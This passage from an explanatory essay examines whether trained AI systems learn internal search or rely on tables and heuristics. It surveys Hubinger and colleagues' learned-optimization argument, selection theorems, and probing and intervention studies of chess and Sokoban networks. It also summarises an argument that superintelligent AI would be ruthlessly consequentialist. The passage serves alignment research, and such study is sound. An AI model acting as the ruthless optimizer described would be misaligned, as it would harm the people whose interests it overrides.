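With these numbers, no mixture of tuning and search does better than the best of the two extremes. With four situations, x* = 0, so training produces a system that does not search. With 100, x* = 50, so training puts everything into search. The two extremes do equally well at 20 situations. With a different f, the best result may be a mixture. Once some search exists, adding one more bit of it takes about f′(x) bits away from tuning, or f′(x)/N per situation, so it is worth adding as long as f′(x) is less than N.

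Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the model with evolution. Evolution has directly tuned the policies that plants follow, and these must be simple because they have to work in a wide range of conditions. Animals with nervous systems can work out what to do from information about their immediate surroundings, so their behaviour can be much more complex.

They also call it a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most damaging assumption is that each situation requires a completely different policy. The rule "move one step along the line towards the destination" answers all 20 questions about the five towns, so a learning algorithm that found it would not have to divide its effort by 20. When situations share a rule, the effective N is smaller than the number of situations. The formula therefore shows that search beats something very like a table when there are many situations,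 but it does not compare search with heuristics.

The model also assumes that a given amount of search is equally hard to build however varied the environment is, because search is a general procedure. This is plausible for the procedure itself, but a system that compares plans also has to predict their results, and a more varied environment has more causes and effects to learn.

### Heuristics that are good enough

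If heuristics can be compact and cover many inputs, training may not need search. Hubinger and colleagues accept this for noughts and crosses, where a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. A driver with a compass could navigate a large road network by following the rule "take the road that points most nearly towards the destination". This rule takes up almost no space because, unlike a planner, it doesn't need to contain the map. It often works, but it fails whenever the best route starts by leading away from the destination, for example to reach a bridge.

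A defender of the argument can reply that recording many exceptions takes a lot of space. On the map of 10,000 towns discussed earlier, an exception for one pair of towns takes about 28 bits, enough to name the towns and pick one of three roads. The planner's map takes about 550,000 bits, so about 20,000 exceptions would take as much space. There are almost 100 million pairs of towns, so the compass rule would have to be right for about 99.98% of them for the rule plus its exceptions to be shorter than a perfect planner.

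This reply depends on how close to perfect the system must be. If one wrong turn in ten is acceptable in training, the compass rule may need no exceptions. The exceptions may also follow patterns, so that another heuristic, such as "to cross the river, go to the nearest bridge first", can replace thousands of entries. Pressure towards compression favours a few general heuristics over a long list of special ones, but it does not show that those few must include a search.

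The best defence of this expectation is that hard problems contain other problems. Building a bridge involves raising money, choosing a site and hiring engineers, and each of these involves further problems that may never have come up in that combination before. A system that can break almost any problem into parts needs fewer separate heuristics than one that has to recognize every case. This is a reason to expect general problem-solving in systems trained on a very wide range of tasks, but much less reason to expect it in a system trained on one narrow task, where the generality of search isn't useful.

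Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could make learned optimizers less likely by restricting tasks, for example by building many specialized services instead of one general system. Yudkowsky's remark about weak problems answers this proposal. He doubts that everyone will stop at narrow systems, though he does not deny that such systems could be safe.

### The cost of searching

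A short program can take a long time to run. If three roads lead out of every town, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, ways to make 20 moves, and a planner that tried them all would take too long to help a driver at a junction. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a penalty on running time would push training away from search and towards heuristics worked out in advance. They also offer the "speculative conjecture" that the smallest or shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can never be an optimizer, because comparing candidates would use gates or layers that a better design might save.

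Neural networks face a constraint of this kind. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each token, which limits how many steps can depend on the results of earlier ones. Even a simple search procedure is of no use to the network if it needs more of these sequential steps than the layers allow.

But good search methods do not try every possibility. A planner that stores the shortest route it has found to each town needs to look along each of the 15,000 roads at most twice, once from each end. People working on a hard problem likewise spend much of their effort on subproblems and analogies, and only occasionally compare complete solutions. A system that can store intermediate results can also spread its work over many steps. Hubinger and colleagues expect such memory to favour learned optimizers. A language model has a form of this memory when it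 writes out its reasoning and reads it back.

This reply keeps the prediction of search but makes it less definite, because a planner that relies on remembered results and rules of thumb starts to resemble a collection of heuristics. Barnett thinks there will be no yes-or-no answer to whether a model is an optimizer. He expects models to do something like optimization on some inputs and not on others, and to stop optimizing when an input is too different from the training data. If he is right, step 5 could hold for the familiar parts of a task without producing a general optimizer.

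### Search that is over before the system answers

Another objection is that difficult tasks do require search, but the search can happen during training. The builders of chess tablebases searched for five months, and using the finished table takes only a look-up. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that, for many of the models then in use, it was generally better for the learning algorithm to do most of the optimization, because developers used far more computing power to train a model than to run it. The result would be a network of highly tuned heuristics.

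Those who expect internal search reply that search during training can prepare a system only for situations that training anticipates. When the commuter's road closes, the habit is useless, but someone who can plan finds another route at once. A system without internal search has to wait for the learning algorithm to change it. In a sufficiently varied world, most situations are new in some respect, so internal search would constantly be useful. Stored decisions in general have the same coverage problem as a table built from data. However, a heuristic that happened to cover the closed road would also work, so the dispute still depends on how many new situations heuristics can handle.

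Hubinger and colleagues noted that the best programs of the time for chess, Go and shogi combined learned heuristics with a hand-written search. They took this as a sign that tuning alone does not scale to such games, and thought that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like one. Researchers have since tested this on real networks.

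The same programs suggest that training might avoid learning search if engineers build search into the system. Hubinger and colleagues think built-in search may reduce the benefit of learning another one. The complete system would still be an optimizer, but its programmers would know where the search was and could inspect the search's criterion.

### What gradient descent can find

Even if a search procedure were the shortest solution, training might not find it. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which improves the score through repeated small changes to the parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call a solution reachable if a path of more or less steady improvement leads to it. A search procedure may be hard to reach because most of its parts might have to be in place before any of them improved the score. For example, a planner that generates routes but cannot compare them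 is no better than no planner.

Grokking gives a partial answer. The rule in Nanda and colleagues' network formed gradually, which shows that gradient descent can assemble a procedure with several parts. But that procedure was not a search, and the network was trained on only one task, so this does not show that a search would form in the same way.

The other difficulty is that a search could be a shorter program than a set of heuristics and still need a larger network. A programmer can write the step of a search once and put it in a loop. A network without loops needs a separate copy of the step in each layer that performs it, much as McDermott's conversion wrote out Aunt Bertha's loop once for every turn. Ten rounds of search may therefore take ten times as many parameters as one, while ten heuristics that work side by side need only a single layer each. Evolution may also be a misleading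 precedent. It selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, and Hubinger and colleagues think this creates pressure to compress the brain's design. Gradient descent lacks that pressure because it sets each parameter directly.

Defenders need gradient descent only to favour compact solutions, not to find the shortest possible program. One argument that it does favour them is that more parameter settings implement a compact solution. If a solution depends on only some of the parameters, the others can take any values without changing it. A solution that fixes 20 fewer bits of the parameters has about a million (2^20) times as many settings, so training should be more likely to arrive at one of them.

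This supports a bias towards solutions that are compact as networks. It leaves open whether search makes a more compact network than a bundle of heuristics that does equally well in training, and gradient descent starts from a particular point instead of choosing among all settings at random. Hubinger and colleagues find it more plausible that the program with the shortest source code would be an optimizer than that realistic training would produce one, and say it is unclear how much realistic training selects for optimizers.

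### Imitation as another origin

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) returns to the question of origin in an imaginary dialogue between its author and an optimist about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The dialogue begins with a clod of earth, which is not ruthless because it cannot do anything. But random actions would almost never run innovative companies for years or invent new scientific paradigms, so if an AI could do these things, there must be an explanation of how it finds the right actions. A footnote links this need for an explanation to Yudkowsky's essay on the look-up table.

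The author thinks only two explanations work in practice. The first, which the post calls consequentialism, is that the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. The second is imitation, in which developers train an AI to predict what a skilled human would do and then let it take the predicted actions. The author claims that large language models owe their impressive abilities almost entirely to imitation.

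Imitation complicates the argument from the look-up table. A system trained to imitate people could match a powerful optimizer without having been selected for its own ability to search, because the people who produced the data did the searching. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky imagines a similar case, in which a chatbot remixes what people have written about consciousness, and he locates the consciousness in the people who wrote the original text. The fact that a system's behaviour needs an explanation is therefore not enough to show that the trained system searches internally.

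To reach the stronger conclusion, the author argues that imitation cannot take an AI far beyond human knowledge. Millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no new human data, could make progress comparable to human history only if they had some way to decide which new ideas to keep. The author argues that this selection must ultimately depend on whether the ideas achieve something, because errors would otherwise accumulate. The author also argues that the influence of the original imitation would fade as the process continued.

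In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a reader asked why search and imitation should be the only two ways to do impressive things. The author answered that conventional programming can also do them but probably cannot produce superintelligence, and that if another promising approach existed, many people would be working on it. This argument supports taking the two explanations seriously but does not prove that there are no others. Another reader noted that developers are using more reinforcement learning on language models, which makes it less certain that the models' abilities come mostly from imitation. The author replied that reinforcement learning could use a large share of the computing power without having a large share of the influence.

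A third objection is that a perfect imitator of humans could presumably invent things too, since humans invented writing. The post's author thinks language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but cannot imitate the process of learning in a way that would carry over to a subject nobody has yet invented. Imitation and search may also be less separate than the post's author suggests, because people compare plans when they decide what to do. Hubinger and colleagues think that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgement, and that a system able to reason about other people's optimization could probably use the same machinery to optimize. In that case, a system trained only to copy people could end up searching because the people it copies do.

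## Attempts to prove that a capable system cannot be a table

The case for internal search depends on judgements about which solutions are compact and which ones training can find. Several researchers have tried to replace these judgements with theorems, usually about agents, meaning systems that steer their surroundings towards particular outcomes. The underlying question is whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Scott Garrabrant asked it in a short 2019 post, according to *Agent structure problem*, an introduction by Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents.

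### Garrabrant's question

Garrabrant did not precisely define either term. He suggested that an agent-like architecture might have a model of the world, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal. The route planner for the five towns fits this description because it compares possible routes on a map to find a short one. A table of its answers behaves the same way without comparing anything, so the answer to his question might seem to be no.

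Garrabrant did not accept the table as a direct counterexample, because the only way to get a table that behaves like an agent might be to use an agent-like architecture to search for it. A program that prints every possible table doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to pick out the right one. His longer conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to somebody's attention. The last option covers the case where a philosopher stipulates that a lucky draw produced the right table.

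This makes the conjecture more plausible but less informative about the finished program. In the discussion, a reader brought up the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. Garrabrant replied that he wanted his definition of agent-like architecture to include evolution, which produced the wasp. A definition that broad would presumably include learning algorithms too. Every trained system would then have an agent-like architecture in its history, and the conjecture would be true of a trained table as well as a trained planner. A theorem about what training produces has to leave out the history and exclude tables in some other way.

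### The agent structure problem

Dovetail calls the agent-like structure problem a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* adds that this structure usually involves a search procedure. In *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem* (2022), John Wentworth asks about systems that steer far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. He accepts that one such system without a world model or planning could refute the claim. But he would not be surprised if a supposed counterexample worked only under very specific conditions, and he would then revise the question. A table that happens to cover exactly the inputs it receives might be such a counterexample.

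Alex Altair and colleagues worked on the problem in early 2024 and set out what a theorem would need in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. For them, an agent has a world model that it updates as observations arrive, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that selects the best result. They use "policy" for anything that may or may not have this structure. At each step, the policy receives an observation, updates its memory and acts, and the action changes the state of the environment. The theorem they have in mind would filter the possible policies:

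1. Choose a varied class of environments and run every policy in all of them for T steps.
2. Give each policy a single score for its performance across the environments, such as the average value of the states it brings about.
3. Discard every policy that scores more than ε below the ideal.
4. Discard every policy with a description longer than L bits.
5. Measure the degree of agent structure, A(π), of each remaining policy π. An ideal agent has A = 1, and a look-up table presumably has A = 0.

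The aim is to find a function g that approaches 1 as T grows and ε shrinks, such that A(π) ≥ g(L, T, ε) for every remaining policy. Someone could then use a trained network's size, running time and score to calculate the minimum amount of agent structure it must have, without looking inside it.

Step 4 removes the tables by limiting length to L, but this works only when the policies run for enough steps. Suppose a policy receives one bit and outputs one bit at each step, and the shortest description of an agent takes a million bits. L must be at least a million, or the filter would discard the agent too. If L is exactly a million, a table for 18 steps passes, with 524,286 one-bit entries, while a table for 19 steps has 1,048,574 and is too long.

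Short heuristics are harder to exclude. If all the environments are mazes without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" solves every one of them, and it contains no model or plan. Altair and colleagues want a class of environments in which no such rule does well, but they do not specify one. They have not defined A either, and say they do not yet have even a conjecture, because a conjecture must be precise enough to be true or false. They also accept that some policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure. Dovetail notes that this would be good news for safety, because such systems could be reliable in many environments without the dangers of agents.

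### How many correct answers rule out a table

The forum post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* proves a much smaller claim. It concerns a black box that seems to compute a function f, and how many correct answers the box must give before an observer who knows the length of its program can be sure that the program is not a look-up table. The post defines a look-up table as a program that stores a representation of each input and each output, and answers by searching the list. A program "actually" calculates f if it is finite and returns f(x) for every possible x.

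The proof finds the shortest table that could give the correct answers. Suppose the table has m cells, half for inputs and half for outputs. The same string may appear in several cells, so let there be N different strings, with string i appearing in n_i cells. To save space, the table can store a codeword of l_i bits in place of string i. The cells then take up

n_1 l_1 + n_2 l_2 + ... + n_N l_N bits.

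The codewords cannot all be short, because the program has to be able to tell where one ends and the next begins. The Kraft–McMillan inequality states this limit exactly:

2^(−l_1) + 2^(−l_2) + ... + 2^(−l_N) ≤ 1.

Four codewords of two bits each, for example, use up the whole allowance, since 4 × 1/4 = 1. If one of them is cut to a single bit, some of the others have to become longer. The total is smallest when l_i = log2(m/n_i), which gives the shortest codewords to the most common strings. The smallest possible table therefore takes up

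L_min = Σ n_i log2(m/n_i) = m H(P),

where H(P) is the entropy of the cells, or the average number of bits of information in a cell picked at random. The program also needs instructions for encoding, searching and decoding, so its full length is greater than L_min.

The post's example is a function that appends a thousand zeros to a string. If all the tested inputs and outputs are different, L_min is m log2(m), which reaches a million bits at about 63,000 cells. A million-bit program that gives more than about 31,500 correct answers is therefore not a table. It might still compute a different function that agrees with f only on the tested inputs.

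The bound holds for tables as the post defines them, but an ordinary table can be shorter because it does not need to store its inputs. For the 20 next turns on the five-town map, the formula gives about 166 bits. The same answers fit in 40 bits if the table lists them in the alphabetical order of their questions, because each answer's position then identifies its question. A bound for such tables can count only the outputs, but it still grows with the number of inputs unless a pattern in the outputs makes them easy to compress.

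A neural network with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so by the same calculation it would have to be able to answer about 200 billion questions correctly to rule out a look-up table. A random sample of questions is enough to test this, as in Shieber's argument about the Turing test. If there are 10^12 possible questions, all with different answers, a perfect score on 1,000 chosen at random would be overwhelming evidence that the network can answer more than 500 billion, over twice as many as a table of the same size could store.

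### What a limit on size leaves

Several comments below *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* describe programs that are neither plain tables nor direct calculations. One example squares the last digit of a number by taking the remainder after division by 10 and looking up its square in a ten-entry table. The post's author counts this as computing the function because the first step captures something important about it. Another commenter imagines a program that can check whether an answer is right but has no method for finding one, so it searches through every possible answer. Such a program can also be very short. Both programs, and a heuristic that covers the same inputs, could be much shorter than a table, so the bound excludes the table but gives no reason to prefer the search to the heuristic.

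One reader objected that calculating a function is, in practice, just a very good way to compress its table. The author replied that the difference can show up in behaviour. A table with fewer entries than there are possible inputs lacks an entry for at least one input, x_0, so it does not return f(x_0) as a program that computes f would. A table that covered every input would also count as computing f, but it would have to be about as large as the set of inputs. People do not store a representation of everything they could see or hear, and a language model is smaller than the set of sentences someone could type into it. If such a system computes its function for every input, its output must therefore differ from that of any table its own size for at least one input. The reader still thought that "what specific algorithm" a system uses nearly always matters more for predicting its behaviour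 than whether it uses a table, and the author agreed this was fair.

The argument about x_0 assumes that a missing entry leads to a wrong answer. But if the correct output is 0 for all but ten inputs, a table with ten entries and the instruction "otherwise return 0" is right for every input, even if there are infinitely many. Another commenter asked about a table that first converts each input into one of a few index numbers, and suggested counting the different outputs instead of the inputs. The author agreed that any argument ruling out a table anywhere in the program is limited by the number of different outputs. The last-digit program, for example, needs only ten stored squares for an unlimited number of inputs.

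Even when x_0 exists, it may be gibberish that nobody will ever enter. The argument also does not show that a small program without a table gets x_0 right. A network that generalizes well but imperfectly may also get it wrong.

### Recovering a causal model from decisions

Other theorems are meant to show that a capable agent must have a model of its environment, rather than to exclude tables directly. An early one is the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which people often take to mean that any good controller of a system must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that it shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state. Such a controller could take the same action in every state. A look-up table is also a deterministic function of its inputs, so the theorem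 does not distinguish tables from systems that contain a model.

Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns causal models, which specify what influences what and with what probabilities. An agent makes one decision, which affects its utility (its score) but none of the environmental variables that the utility depends on. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn. Somebody then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at a certain value, and tells the agent about the change. The agent has to decide well without further training, whichever variables are changed, even if a random process chooses between several changes.

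For almost all decision problems of this kind, the optimal decisions under all such changes determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the utility. If the agent's regret, the gap between its expected utility and the best possible, is at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate model. For small δ, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to work out good decisions.

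A driver choosing between a low road and a high road shows how the recovery works. The low road saves 10 minutes when it is dry and costs an extra 30 minutes when it floods. An observer knows these times but wants to find the probability p of a flood when it rains. If rain is certain, the low road saves 10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p minutes on average. The observer now tells the driver that it will rain with probability q and that otherwise somebody will flood the road deliberately. The low road's expected advantage becomes

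q(10 − 40p) − 30(1 − q).

The observer varies q and watches which road the driver chooses. If the driver switches roads at q = 5/6, the two must be equally good at that point. Setting the expression to zero gives 10 − 40p = 6, so p = 0.1. The observer can then repeat the procedure with "it will not rain". If the probability of a flood comes out lower, rain makes floods more likely. The observer can therefore infer both the causal link and its strength from the driver's choices, without the driver stating a probability.

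### Recovering a model from goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions change their surroundings, which the 2024 theorem does not cover. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe all of them and reach each from any other, and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes. It also assumes that the agent always chooses the same action given the same goal and history. Goals may consist of several steps in a set order, and may offer alternatives, such as mending a machine or finding an engineer. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

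Suppose that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

To find a probability, the recovery procedure offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a driver who tries to cross a mountain pass gets through with probability 0.7 and otherwise has to turn back. The procedure asks the driver either to turn left, then try the pass ten times and get through at most k times, or to turn right, then try it ten times and get through more than k times. The driver can return to the pass after each attempt, so the chance of success depends only on the binomial distribution. The first turn shows which alternative the driver is pursuing.

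For k = 6, the chance of getting through more than six times is about 65%, so a driver who always picks the better alternative turns right. For k = 7, the chance of getting through at most seven times is about 62%, so the driver turns left. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of 7/10. A driver with δ = 0.5 could make the worse choice in both cases and switch anywhere from 6 to 8, so the estimate would lie between 0.6 and 0.8, a range that narrows with more attempts.

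Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents did not meet the theorem's conditions, because at every depth tested they failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

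Both theorems are selection theorems, which infer something about a system's structure from the performance it was selected for. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continued this work, focusing on robust decisions under uncertainty. It cites both papers and an information-theoretic analysis of world models by Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Altair.

### Whether a table contains a model

The recovery procedures use only the agent's choices, so they work as well on a complete table. In the mountain example, the table has eleven entries that give the first turn for k = 0 to k = 10, and a reader can find the probability of 0.7 from them. The table meets every condition of the theorem if the system it matches does. Richens and colleagues state that the result holds for any architecture, but that it proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Richens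 and Everitt likewise call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model.

"Contains a model" therefore means that someone could work out the model from the system's behaviour. The table contains a model in this sense, although it never predicts anything. It also need not have learned the model, although both papers use the word "learned". A table that came about by chance would encode the same probabilities without having received any information about the environment.

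The five-town map shows how much this depends on what the table covers. All the shortest routes run along the line A–C–B–D–E, so the 20 next turns would be the same without the direct roads A–B and C–D, and nobody could recover those two roads from the table. In the larger table that also covers road closures, the entry for getting from A to B when the road A–C is closed is "B", which reveals the direct road.

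The 2025 theorem implies a minimum size for the system, but ruling out a table by its size would require a maximum. If a short procedure can recover the model from the policy, the policy's description cannot be much shorter than the model's. A table easily meets this minimum. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 possible transitions, and eleven bets on each take only 22,000 one-bit entries. The agent must also carry out the goals after its first move, and a strict table for this would need up to 20^100, or about 10^130, entries for the hundredth step of a single goal. But the theorem sets no maximum size, so it does not rule out even a table this large.

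### Which assumption does the work

The argument in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* depends on the limit on size, because without it a table can match any finite set of correct answers. Altair and colleagues also rely on a size limit to exclude tables, although their proposal needs high performance in varied environments to have any hope of excluding heuristics. They mention robustness as another filter, since a larger class of environments may include observations for which a given table has no entries. But this excludes only a table of fixed size, because a larger table could cover the new observations.

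The 2025 theorem depends mainly on the agent having many goals that take several steps. Low regret matters less, because greater depth can make up for it. For a transition probability of 1/2, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.1 for an optimal agent with goals of depth 51. The guarantee is the same for an agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate, if its goals have depth 5,001. Richens and colleagues also prove that even a perfect agent reveals nothing about the transition probabilities if all its goals concern only the next state, because it can choose the action most likely to succeed without determining how likely that is.

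Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem depends on the wide range of changes to the environment, because these force the agent's decisions to reflect every causal link. Low regret matters more here than in the later theorem, since the agent makes only one decision and depth cannot compensate for poor choices.

Combining a limit on size with many goals gives a stronger result than either alone. A system that is too small to be a table but does well on enough goals must encode a model of its environment in a more compact form. Such a system could still rely on a heuristic. For example, the rule "move one step along the line towards the destination" uses the order of the five towns to answer every question, but it never compares two routes. A wider range of goals makes it harder to find a rule that covers them all, which supports the informal argument for search. None of these theorems shows that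 a compact system must generate and compare plans.

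## What has been found inside trained networks

The theorems don't show how any particular network arrives at its answers, so researchers have looked inside some networks. Much of this work uses chess and puzzles. People know how to write search programs for these by hand, which gives researchers an idea of what a learned search might look like.

### A network trained on a search program's answers

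Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, came close to carrying out the thought experiment. Their optimizer was Stockfish 16, a chess program that chooses moves by examining many possible continuations. They took positions from 10 million games on Lichess and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained transformers with no built-in search, the largest with 270 million parameters, to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

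A short program plays the game by getting the network's rating of each legal move and picking the move with the highest one. The program looks only one move ahead, like one that plays from a tablebase, so any further look-ahead has to happen inside the network. In fast games on Lichess, the system reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, with a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right.

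A look-up table of the training data could not have done this. Only 14.7% of the positions in the test games had also occurred in training, most of them very early in the game, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had. The network was also too small to hold such a table. Each estimate falls into one of 128 bands, so storing every estimate separately would take seven bits each, or about 107 billion bits in total. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, the network could store about one billion bits.

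It is less clear what the network learned instead. Ruoss and colleagues describe it as an approximation of Stockfish's search algorithm, but they tested only its output, which good heuristics for judging a position at a glance might also produce. The network also fell well short of matching Stockfish. Against other programs, it was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2713 with the same 50 milliseconds per move, a gap at which the weaker player can expect roughly 8% of the points. The network even had some help in positions that were almost certainly won. It tended to wander between ways of winning, because they all had ratings near 100%, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves.

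One of their experiments is weak evidence of step-by-step computation. Among smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, the two-layer network solved 54.7% of the puzzles, the four-layer network 40.5% and the eight-layer network 79.5%. Adding layers beyond 16 brought no further gain. A search would need several layers because each step depends on the results of the one before, but heuristics that build on one another would also need several layers.

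### Look-ahead in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the inside of a similar network. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a hand-written search. The researchers used the network alone, which has 109 million parameters and still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It too learned from a search program's output, in this case the results of searches that used an earlier network.

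Leela's network keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists in each of its 15 layers. These numbers are called activations, and the network computes them for each input, whereas its parameters stay fixed after training. Jenner and colleagues suspected that a network that looked ahead would store information about a future move in the list for the square where the piece would land. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move is good only because of the rook move that follows, so if the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

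They tested this with a method called activation patching:

1. Change the puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela prefers a different move.
2. Run the network on the changed position and record its activations.
3. Run it on the original puzzle, but replace the activations on one square in one layer with the recorded ones.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

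A large fall means the replaced activations held information the network needed. To rule out simple heuristics as far as possible, Jenner and colleagues picked changes that had little effect on a weaker network's choice of move.

In layer 10, replacing the activations on the landing square of the third move lowered a probability of 50% to 13% on average. The researchers then set aside this square, the landing square of the first move and the square they had changed. Even the most important of the other 61 squares in each puzzle had a smaller average effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

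They also found a route the information takes. Transformers move information between positions through components called attention heads. One head in the twelfth layer often connects the landing square of the third move to that of the first, and a single number sets how strong this connection is. Setting this number to zero had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

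These experiments show that the network looks ahead along one line of play, but not that it compares several lines, which it would have to do to count as searching. The puzzles were also unusual. Jenner and colleagues kept only the 22,500 of 900,000 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because these were the most likely to require look-ahead. The results were weaker when the opponent did not reply by capturing the piece that had just moved.

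Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also found evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves, although this look-ahead varied greatly with the position. Look-ahead can also occur without determining the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or something else overrides it. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead.

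### Readable plans and plans in use

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, which is a small, simple model, to predict the third move from Leela's activations. It was 92% accurate. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so the probe could not have been working out the moves by itself.

A successful probe is only limited evidence of planning. On the five-town map, the question "from A to E" determines the whole route, so a probe could learn to predict the third turn from any system that stores the question, including one that looks up each turn in a table and never represents a route. Researchers can partly allow for this by training another probe on the raw input and comparing the two. Even if the network does compute a plan, the plan might not affect what the network does.

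To find out, researchers change the activations so that the probe reads a different plan, leave everything else as it was, and check whether the behaviour changes to match. The clearest results from such interventions come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

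### An agent that benefits from extra time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an agent by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. The agent gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. It had no built-in search procedure or model of the rules. Its network, which follows a 2019 design by Arthur Guez and colleagues, has 1.29 million parameters and three layers that run three times before each move. The network also carries activations over from one move to the next, so it can continue earlier computation.

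Guez and colleagues had found that this kind of agent solves more levels if it has to wait before its first move. During these "thinking steps", the network repeatedly receives the same picture of the level. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. (A later paper from the same group gives the same figure for ten presentations of the first picture.) The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. In levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

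The agent had also learned on its own to gain time. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowered its score, and most of these circles began within the first five steps of a level. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also tested replacing each circle with an equally long wait. In at least 60% of the levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps.

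A complete table could in principle produce this behaviour, because seeing a level six times is a different input history from seeing it once, and the table could store a better move for the longer history. But training never forced the agent to wait, so there is no obvious reason training would have filled those entries with better moves. A network that keeps improving a plan between moves would benefit from the wait automatically.

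### Reading and changing the agent's plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained probes on an agent of the same design. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 parameters, and both did far better than probes that received the raw picture of the level. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the grid, they usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets.

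The paths became more accurate when the agent had extra time. Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The better their probes could read a plan from a copy, the more additional levels that copy tended to solve when it had five thinking steps.

To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short path, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They changed the activations for the short path to represent "never step here" and those at the start of the long path to point along it. With these changes in the last layer, the agent took the long path and solved the level in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. In levels with a choice of two routes for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Both tests used 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting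 25 simple designs.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on difficult standard levels. They used similar probes, but found a large difference between them:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1 score, where 100 is perfect) | Interventions that changed the move as intended | Cases where at least one alternative direction worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
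| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The last column takes into account that the agent seldom made pushes that would obviously trap a box, even after an intervention. By either measure, the plan found with the box probe is one the agent uses. The agent probe also predicted future moves fairly well, but changing what it read had little effect. From the accuracy scores alone, one might have concluded that the agent used both plans.

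*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later explained part of this difference. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, which makes 96 "channels". The researchers inspected each channel and found that 59 of them recorded future paths. For example, a channel for "right" is active on the squares from which a box will move right. When they changed the agent's path channels directly, the move changed as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with at most 20.7% for the earlier probe. The probe had also given weight to activations that merely correlated with the plan. The success rate was still lower than for boxes, because the agent's own path matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

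### How the agent builds its plan

Because the path channels can be read without a probe, Taufeeque and colleagues could examine the connections between them and work out much of the procedure:

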